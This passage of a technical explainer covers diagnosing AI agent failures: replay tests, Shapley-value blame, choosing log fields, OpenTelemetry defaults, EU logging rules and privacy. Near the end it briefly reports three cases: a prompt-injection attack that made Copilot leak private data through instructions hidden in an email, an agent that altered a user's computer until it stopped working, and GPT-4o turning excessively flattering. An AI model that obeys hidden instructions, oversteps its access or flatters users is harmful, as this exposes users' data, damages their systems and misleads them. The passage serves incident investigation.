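| The engineers replace the resolver's response | Substituted: the right person's record | Succeeds | The resolver was the cause |
| The agent attaches `lopez-1` at step 2 | Live: the right person's record | Succeeds | Step 2 was the cause |

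The test in the second row wrongly rules out the real origin, because the replay returns the old response even though the agent has now asked about a different customer. The third row appears to confirm that the resolver is faulty. The result would be the same in all 20 runs, so more replays would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

One safeguard is to stop a replay whenever the agent sends a tool a request that doesn't match the recording, then use the live tool or a working copy of it. The engineers can also test the resolver separately. If it returns the right record for each reference, its code is not at fault.

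### Patches that leave the fault in place

A patch can rescue a run without correcting what went wrong. Suppose the engineers add a check after step 7 that compares the changed record with the ticket and reverses any mistake. Every replay might then succeed, although the agent still attaches `lopez-2`. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that repairs 71.3% of failed workflows. Its possible repairs include retries, format checks and more capable models. These can be good ways to fix a workflow, but a run that succeeds with a stronger model doesn't show what went wrong in the original run. The experiments that removed transistors from a microprocessor had a similar weakness, because finding that a transistor affects an outcome doesn't explain the outcome.

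Several precautions help:

- **Limit what the patch can do.** Canale and Soulis allow only one replacement action and remove explanatory text from it, so that the diagnosing model can't slip the agent advice.
- **Look at the suspect step as well as the outcome.** If the note was to blame, removing it should change which reference the agent attaches at step 2.
- **Try the reverse.** Adding the note to runs that normally succeed should make more of them fail.
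- **Put the correction where the mistake was.** Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models became 23 to 93 points more likely to flag a wrong claim when the same words appeared to come from another source instead of the model's own reasoning.

The last precaution isn't always practical. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) replayed coding runs until just before the agent submitted its work, then sent a message correcting a false claim from earlier in the run. Restarting at the claim could have produced code too different from the original to compare. But the message also asked the agent to revise its work, which might have helped by itself. Sending that request without the correction would show how much it helps.

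### When several changes prevent the failure

Ma and colleagues found that different edits could each repair the same failed run, and the replays of the missing email showed the same thing. If either of two corrections would have prevented a failure, a replay can't show which error is the "real" cause. Who&When resolves this by convention, treating the earlier error as the cause. An investigator can instead report both and let the engineers choose the repair that takes less work or prevents more failures.

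The opposite case is easier to miss. Suppose that intake's summary also contained `lopez-2`, and that either the summary or the note alone was enough to mislead the agent.

| Where `lopez-2` appears | Failed runs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Summary and note | 18 |
| Note only | 17 |
| Summary only | 18 |
| Neither | 1 |

Removing only the summary or only the note hardly helps, so an investigator who tested one change at a time would conclude that neither caused the failure. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when no single correction is enough, investigators should blame the error whose correction reduces the failure most. An investigator following that rule here would blame the summary because of a single run out of 20.

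Shah instead divides the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages how much each cause adds to the failure rate over every order in which the causes could be introduced. With two causes, there are two orders:

$$\text{summary} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.90 - 0.05) + (0.90 - 0.85)\big] = 0.45$$

$$\text{note} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.85 - 0.05) + (0.90 - 0.90)\big] = 0.40$$

The two shares add up to 0.85, the full difference between having both causes and having neither. Shah tested the method on a simulated failure that required mistakes at two steps, and it gave those steps nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for ten suspected causes, so Shah's program tests only a sample.

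### When an action can't be repeated

Diagnosing a failure can take many replays, and these shouldn't repeat real actions such as refunding a customer. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and the method doesn't cover real tools with side effects. Engineers can instead replay the run with a copy of the database and an email system that doesn't send anything, provided that both respond as the originals would.

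Investigators may not need to run the dangerous part. In the support case, they could replay step 2 and stop as soon as the agent names a reference. Twenty such replays would test the note without changing any customer's record, but they wouldn't show whether a later component might have caught the mistake.

If a run can't be replayed, a language model can predict what a correction would have done. Wang and colleagues have a model simulate how a partly corrected run would have ended, and report up to 8.27% better step accuracy than earlier methods on Who&When. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint, traces it back to possible origins and has a model judge a proposed repair for each. On failures of agents for wireless networks, this method found 32.52% more of the true causes, in relative terms, than the best competing method.

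These methods can improve a diagnosis, but they don't test it the way a replay does. A model that wrongly identifies the resolver as the cause will probably also predict that fixing the resolver would have made the run succeed.

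## Choosing what to log

Engineers can replay a failure or rule out a cause only if someone decided beforehand to record the evidence they need. Recording everything is expensive and exposes private data, so they need a way to choose what to log without knowing which failure will come next.

### Working backwards from possible causes

Engineers can check before a failure happens whether two causes would leave the same record:

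1. List the plausible causes.
2. Write down what each would leave in the record under the current settings.
3. Find pairs of causes that would look the same.
4. Add the cheapest field that separates each pair.
5. Inject each fault deliberately and check that the record distinguishes it.

Suppose the engineers at the support desk list five ways Lopez's new address could reach the wrong record. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the trace would show the same operations and the same failed check in all five cases. The table shows what four extra fields would contain in each case.

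| Cause | Reference from intake | References in retrieved notes | Reference the agent attached | Owner of the record the resolver returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake passes on the wrong reference | `lopez-2` | None | `lopez-2` | `lopez-2` |
| A memory note misleads the agent | `lopez-1` | `lopez-2` | `lopez-2` | `lopez-2` |
| The agent makes the mistake unprompted | `lopez-1` | None | `lopez-2` | `lopez-2` |
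| The resolver returns the wrong record | `lopez-1` | None | `lopez-1` | `lopez-2` |
| The update tool writes to the wrong record | `lopez-1` | None | `lopez-1` | `lopez-1` |

Every row is different, so the four fields are enough to distinguish the faults on this list. All four are also necessary. Without the reference from intake, an intake fault looks like an unprompted mistake by the agent. Without the notes, so does a misleading note. Without the reference the agent attached, an unprompted mistake looks like a resolver fault. Without the resolver's result, a resolver fault looks like an update tool fault.

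An engineer might have started by logging a different field, the record that the database changed. That field would contain the wrong person's record in all five cases, so it would help detect the failure but not explain it.

The notes column shows only that the agent saw `lopez-2` in a note. The agent might have made the same choice without seeing it, and the engineers would have to replay the run to find out. The list may also be incomplete, so the engineers should add to it after every incident that surprises them.

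### Checking the log with known faults

The engineers can now cause each of the five faults on purpose in a test system. A program can then compare the resulting records after removing timestamps and run identifiers. If two faults leave identical records, the log is missing a field needed to tell them apart.

The test faults have to look like real ones. To simulate a bad choice by the agent, a test program could swap the reference after the model answers. But if the model's logged answer still contains `lopez-1`, the record will have a mismatch that a real bad choice wouldn't produce, and the test will be too easy.

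The next step is to give the records, without the answers, to the people or models who will diagnose real incidents. Some records should lack one of the four fields, to test whether the investigators abstain. Diagnosing a fault correctly 20 times out of 20 would be encouraging, but an investigator who is wrong 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing so ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$).

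Such tests can be inexpensive. Zhu and Pu estimate that repeating their whole study of roughly 56,000 test cases would cost about $2,400 in model charges, or about four cents per case. A company would also have to pay for running its own agents. Creating the faults may take more work. Huo and colleagues write that agent frameworks rarely let developers inject problems such as tool timeouts, and that there is no accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs.

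### Failures that leave no message

Programmers have long had to guess which log messages they would need. In *Be Conservative* (2012), Yuan, Park and colleagues examined 250 randomly chosen failures reported by users of five widely used programs, including the Apache web server and the PostgreSQL database. In 142 of them (57%), the program logged nothing relevant between the original fault and the visible symptom.

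Failures with a related message took less time to fix. In the three programs for which the paper gives times, the median time to fix them was 1.4 to 3 times shorter. The message may not account for the whole difference, since failures that are easy to log may also be easy to fix.

Many of the gaps were avoidable. In 46 of the 142 silent failures, the program had detected an error but didn't log it. In another 39, a routine check, such as testing whether a system call had failed, would have detected the error. One user of Squid, a web proxy, reported that it kept running out of file descriptors, which a program needs to open files and connections. The user and the developers exchanged 45 rounds of messages without finding out why. The developers then logged a connection error that the code was already checking for, and quickly found the cause.

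Yuan and colleagues built Errlog, a tool that finds unlogged errors and adds log messages for them. It slowed programs by an average of 1.4%. In a test with 20 programmers, its messages reduced diagnosis time by 60.7%.

Errlog would help with an agent's failed tool calls but probably not with `lopez-2`, because attaching a valid reference isn't an error. The closest match in the study is a group of 57 failures that no routine check would have caught. For those, Yuan and colleagues suggest logging which way the program went at branches that testing had never covered. An agent's choice of customer is a similar branch, and tests can cover it only in part.

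Errlog's way of saving space would also be risky here. When the program reaches the same log statement in the same way many times, Errlog records only the first time, the second, the fourth, the eighth and so on. Every address change reaches the same statement, so Errlog would leave most customer references out of the log.

### Measuring what a log entry adds

*Log20* (Zhao, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2017) treats logging as a game of twenty questions, in which each log statement helps narrow down which path a program took through its code. Users set a limit on logging overhead, such as three log entries per request, and the tool looks for the statements within that limit that leave the least uncertainty about the path.

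It measures uncertainty with Shannon entropy. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of path $x$. Let $L_x$ be the log output that this path produces with a set of statements $S$, and $p(L_x)$ the total probability of all paths that produce the same output. The remaining entropy is

$$H_S = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\frac{p(x)}{p(L_x)}$$

This is 0 bits when every path produces a different output, and 3 bits when the log leaves eight equally likely paths, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to tell them apart.

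Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a short function that finds the largest of three numbers. It has nine possible paths. One is for input of the wrong length, and the other eight depend on whether each number is larger than any before it. The table is based on all nine paths being equally likely.

| What the function logs | Average entries per run | Remaining entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3.17 bits |
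| Wrong-length input | 0.11 | 2.67 bits |
| Each new maximum | 1.33 | 1.28 bits |
| Wrong-length input and each new maximum | 1.44 | 1.06 bits |
| Each comparison and each new maximum | 4.00 | 0 bits |

The same measure can rank the support desk's four fields. If the five causes are equally likely, the default record leaves $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. Recording the reference that the agent attached splits the causes into a group of three and a group of two, which leaves

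$$\tfrac{3}{5}\log_2 3 + \tfrac{2}{5}\log_2 2 = 1.35 \text{ bits}$$

Any of the other three fields would separate one cause from the other four and leave 1.6 bits.

| Fields recorded | Causes that still look the same | Remaining entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults only | All five | 2.32 bits |
| Plus the agent's reference | Intake, note and agent; resolver and update tool | 1.35 bits |
| Plus intake's reference | Note and agent; resolver and update tool | 0.80 bits |
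| Plus the resolver's result | Note and agent | 0.40 bits |
| Plus the retrieved notes | None | 0 bits |

A company that can log only one extra field should therefore record the agent's choice, which was also the most important kind of information in Zhu and Pu's experiments.

Log20 estimates the probabilities from ordinary traffic, which would be a mistake here. If failures make up 0.1% of runs, telling the five causes apart reduces the average uncertainty about a run by only $0.001 \times 2.32 \approx 0.002$ bits. A field that separated two equally common kinds of request would reduce it by a full bit without helping to diagnose any failure. The engineers should calculate the entropy among failures only, using their best estimates of how common each cause is.

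Finding the best set of log statements is as slow as in the sensor problems described earlier. One write request in HDFS, a system for storing large files, passes through an average of 1,402 distinct blocks of code, and each could have a log statement. Log20 uses a faster method that can miss the best set. In a small example with a limit of 3.67 log entries per run, the method leaves 0.33 bits of uncertainty, while another pair of statements would have left none.

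It still did much better than programmers placing log statements by hand. In HDFS, its log was as informative as the developers' own with 5% as many entries. Its statements helped diagnose 68% of 41 randomly chosen failures. Zhao and colleagues also counted 21,642 code changes in three systems made only to add log statements, which suggests that developers often discovered what they needed to log after something had failed.

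Log20 can record a variable's value as well as the fact that a statement ran, and one such value may replace several separate log statements. Similarly, in an agent's log, the string `lopez-2` is more useful than several more spans that show only that a step succeeded. Log20 ignores the order of log entries because order is unreliable when many things happen at once. An agent's log should keep the order, since a note that arrived after the agent's choice couldn't have caused that choice.

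### Which fields answer which question

The five causes concern one kind of failure. In general, the fields worth recording for an agent depend on what the company wants to be able to find out.

| Question | Fields that help | Example from the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run fail? | Final status, intended result and actual result | The `lopez-1` record still has the old address |
| Which component was responsible? | Component names, what each received and what it passed on | Intake sent `lopez-1`, and the agent sent `lopez-2` to the resolver |
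| At which step? | Each choice, who made it, and a registry that shows what it referred to | The agent attached `lopez-2` at step 2, and that reference belongs to someone else |
| Why did the model choose that? | Exact prompt, model version, settings, raw reasoning if available, and everything needed for a replay | A note in the prompt mentioned `lopez-2` |

Zhu and Pu's small record of identity, decisions, provenance and verifier evidence also worked on a new set of traces, where models found 76.4% to 99.3% of failure origins. An even smaller record might work, but Zhu and Pu tested only 11 of the 128 possible combinations of the study's seven groups. For example, they didn't test identity, decisions and provenance without verifier evidence.

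### Telling an empty field from a missing one

The field for retrieved notes helps investigators distinguish a mistake prompted by a misleading note from an unprompted one only if a blank always means that the memory store returned nothing. If a blank can also mean that the software failed to record the notes, investigators who find one can't tell which kind of mistake occurred.

Suppose each of these two causes accounts for half of a group of failures, and the software loses the notes field in 10% of runs, whatever the cause. An investigator who reads every blank as "no notes" will blame the agent for 55% of the failures, which includes the 50% it caused and another 5% that had the other cause but lost their notes. About one in 11 of those diagnoses will be wrong, and the investigator will have no way to tell which ones.

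If the software marks the lost fields, the investigator's best possible accuracy is still 95%, because guesses about the marked runs are right only half the time. But every error now falls among the marked runs, so the investigator can abstain on those and be right about the other 90%.

A log should therefore use different values for different kinds of absence:

| Value in the notes field | Meaning |
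|---|---|
| Empty list | The store answered and found no notes |
| Error | The agent asked, but the store didn't answer |
| Withheld | A privacy setting removed the notes |
| Shortened, with the original length | The log contains only part of the text |
| Not recorded | The software lost the notes or never collected them |

A lost span can't be marked, so the log also needs a way to show that whole entries are missing. One way is to number the entries in each run and store the final count separately. The count would reveal that the last tool call is missing, which the call numbers in Alibaba's traces can't do. To catch components that never write telemetry, the company can list everything that takes part in a run and flag any component that has no entries in the log.

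### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI assign each field a requirement level. The levels below come from the version published before OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026.

| Level | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Operation name; for model calls, also the provider |
| Required when applicable or available | Type of error, conversation identifier, requested model, random seed |
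| Recommended | Model that answered, token counts, temperature, reason the model stopped, tool name, tool-call identifier |
| Opt-in | Instructions, messages to and from the model, tool definitions, tool arguments and results, search queries, retrieved documents |

None of the support desk's four fields would appear by default. Even opting in might not capture the text of the notes, because OpenTelemetry specifies only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. If someone later edited the note, the identifier would lead to the new text.

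A team can easily believe it has recorded more than it has. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains how to export telemetry from the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, which has separate settings for exporting traces and capturing content. If a team turned on only trace export, it would see a full tree of model and tool calls but none of their text.

The conventions are also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository still labelled them "Development" in late August 2026 and had no official release. Wang writes from the perspective of TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for model traffic, but any team could follow the recommendation to pin the version it uses and test which fields arrive. Older instrumentation keeps its old field names unless someone changes a setting, so two services may record the same fact under different names. An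 investigator who searched for only one name would find nothing for the other service and might take that absence as evidence.

The conventions have no general field for an agent's choice between candidates, but a company can add one alongside the standard fields. The code that attaches the reference should write this field, so that its value doesn't depend on the model's description of what it did.

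### What investigators need after an incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigations in fields such as aviation, which usually find a chain of causes. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors, such as training or standing instructions, are built into the agent. Contextual factors come from the particular task, its tools and its information. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

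One failure can involve all three. At the support desk, the agent's instructions might not have told it to check the registry, a memory note might have mentioned the wrong customer, and the agent might have assumed that the note was about the person on the ticket. Each of these problems would need a different fix. To find out which of them occurred, Ezell and colleagues call for activity logs, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about its tools.

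Their examples suggest several things that a trace of the run may lack:

- **Changes to the system.** In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's own account suggested that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. A dated history of changes to models, prompts and code would let an investigator consider such combinations.
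- **What the model actually saw.** A coding agent may miss a bug because the surrounding software doesn't show it every error message. A log of the tool's full response would wrongly suggest that the agent had ignored the message, so the company should also record the text that reached the model.
- **Tools that were unavailable.** A support agent that can't reach a customer's order history may give generic advice instead. The conversation would look normal unless the log included the failed request.

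Public databases of AI incidents seldom contain this kind of information, because reporting is voluntary and the material is often sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish between what a company should put in an incident report and what it should keep and show investigators on request. A company that would never publish an agent's full reasoning might still let an investigator read it.

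The framework is a proposal, and its value for diagnosis depends on evidence beyond its categories. An investigator could classify a wrong choice as a cognitive error without knowing whether the agent or a misleading note caused it.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires logging for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, so this requirement could apply to an agent that processes loan applications, but probably not to one that only changes addresses.

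Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The purposes include identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. Under Articles 19 and 26, both the system's provider and the organisation using it must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of these duties would begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

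For most systems, the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain. A lender could keep six months of operation names and error codes and still be unable to find out why its agent rejected the wrong applicant. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft EU code of practice for general-purpose AI asked companies to analyse the root causes of serious incidents, but that the EU hadn't explained how to do so or what information to use.

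### Storage, privacy and security

Recording the right short fields costs almost nothing, but recording everything can be expensive. Suppose the support company handles 10,000 runs a day. Each run makes 40 model calls and has 100,000 tokens of text by the end, which take up about one megabyte with the log's formatting and labels.

| What the company stores | Per run | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| The four fields | About 200 bytes | 2 megabytes |
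| All text, stored once | 1 megabyte | 10 gigabytes |
| The full input of every model call | 20.5 megabytes | 205 gigabytes |

The last row is large because each call usually includes the whole conversation so far. If every call adds 2,500 tokens, the 40 inputs contain $2{,}500 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 40) = 2.05$ million tokens. Storing each piece of text once, with a list of the pieces in each prompt, preserves the same information in close to the space needed for the second row.

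Short fields can protect privacy too. To separate the five causes, an investigator needs to know whether two references match, not whom they belong to. The company could replace each reference with a code computed from it and a secret key. The same reference would always produce the same code, so a mismatch between intake and the agent would remain visible. (The codes still need protection, because anyone with the key can link them to customers.)

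However, short fields record only what somebody expected to need. If the true cause is something not on the list, such as an instruction hidden in the customer's email, the codes would probably make the failure look like an unprompted mistake by the agent. The full prompt could reveal the instruction.

Restricting access to such text can make bugs harder to diagnose, as Anthropic described in a September 2025 postmortem. Three overlapping infrastructure bugs had made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and early September. The company's privacy rules limited when engineers could look at conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic wrote that this protected users but kept engineers from examining the examples they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The privacy rules probably account for only part of the delay in diagnosing them, because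 the bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware and the company's own evaluations didn't catch them.

Anthropic asked users to keep reporting bad answers instead of opening up all conversations, and it planned better tools for investigating those reports without weakening privacy. This works when users notice that something is wrong, but the person registered as `lopez-2` may not notice a changed address until a parcel fails to arrive.

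Logging complete prompts also creates security risks. The logs are attractive to thieves and may contain passwords or access keys that passed through a tool. Ezell and colleagues describe how security testers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal private data by hiding instructions in an email. If a log preserves such an email, the instructions also reach any AI agent that reads the log to diagnose the incident. Logs should also be stored where the agent can't change them. In another of their examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer modified the computer until it no longer worked. A log stored only on that computer might have been lost.

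The external storage that OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive text can have its own access rules, and it can receive the text even when a sampling rule discards the trace. The support company could combine this with short fields as follows. (The retention periods are only examples.)

| Data | Runs | Who can read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded references, statuses, versions and gap marks | All | Engineers on duty | One year |
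| Full prompts, outputs and tool results | All | Named investigators, for a stated reason | 30 days |
| The same text | Failed runs and a random sample of successes | Named investigators, for a stated reason | Six months |

Under this arrangement, if a customer complained after three months about a change that had passed every check, the engineers could still see which component introduced the wrong reference. But they would no longer have the prompt that might explain why, unless that run was in the random sample.
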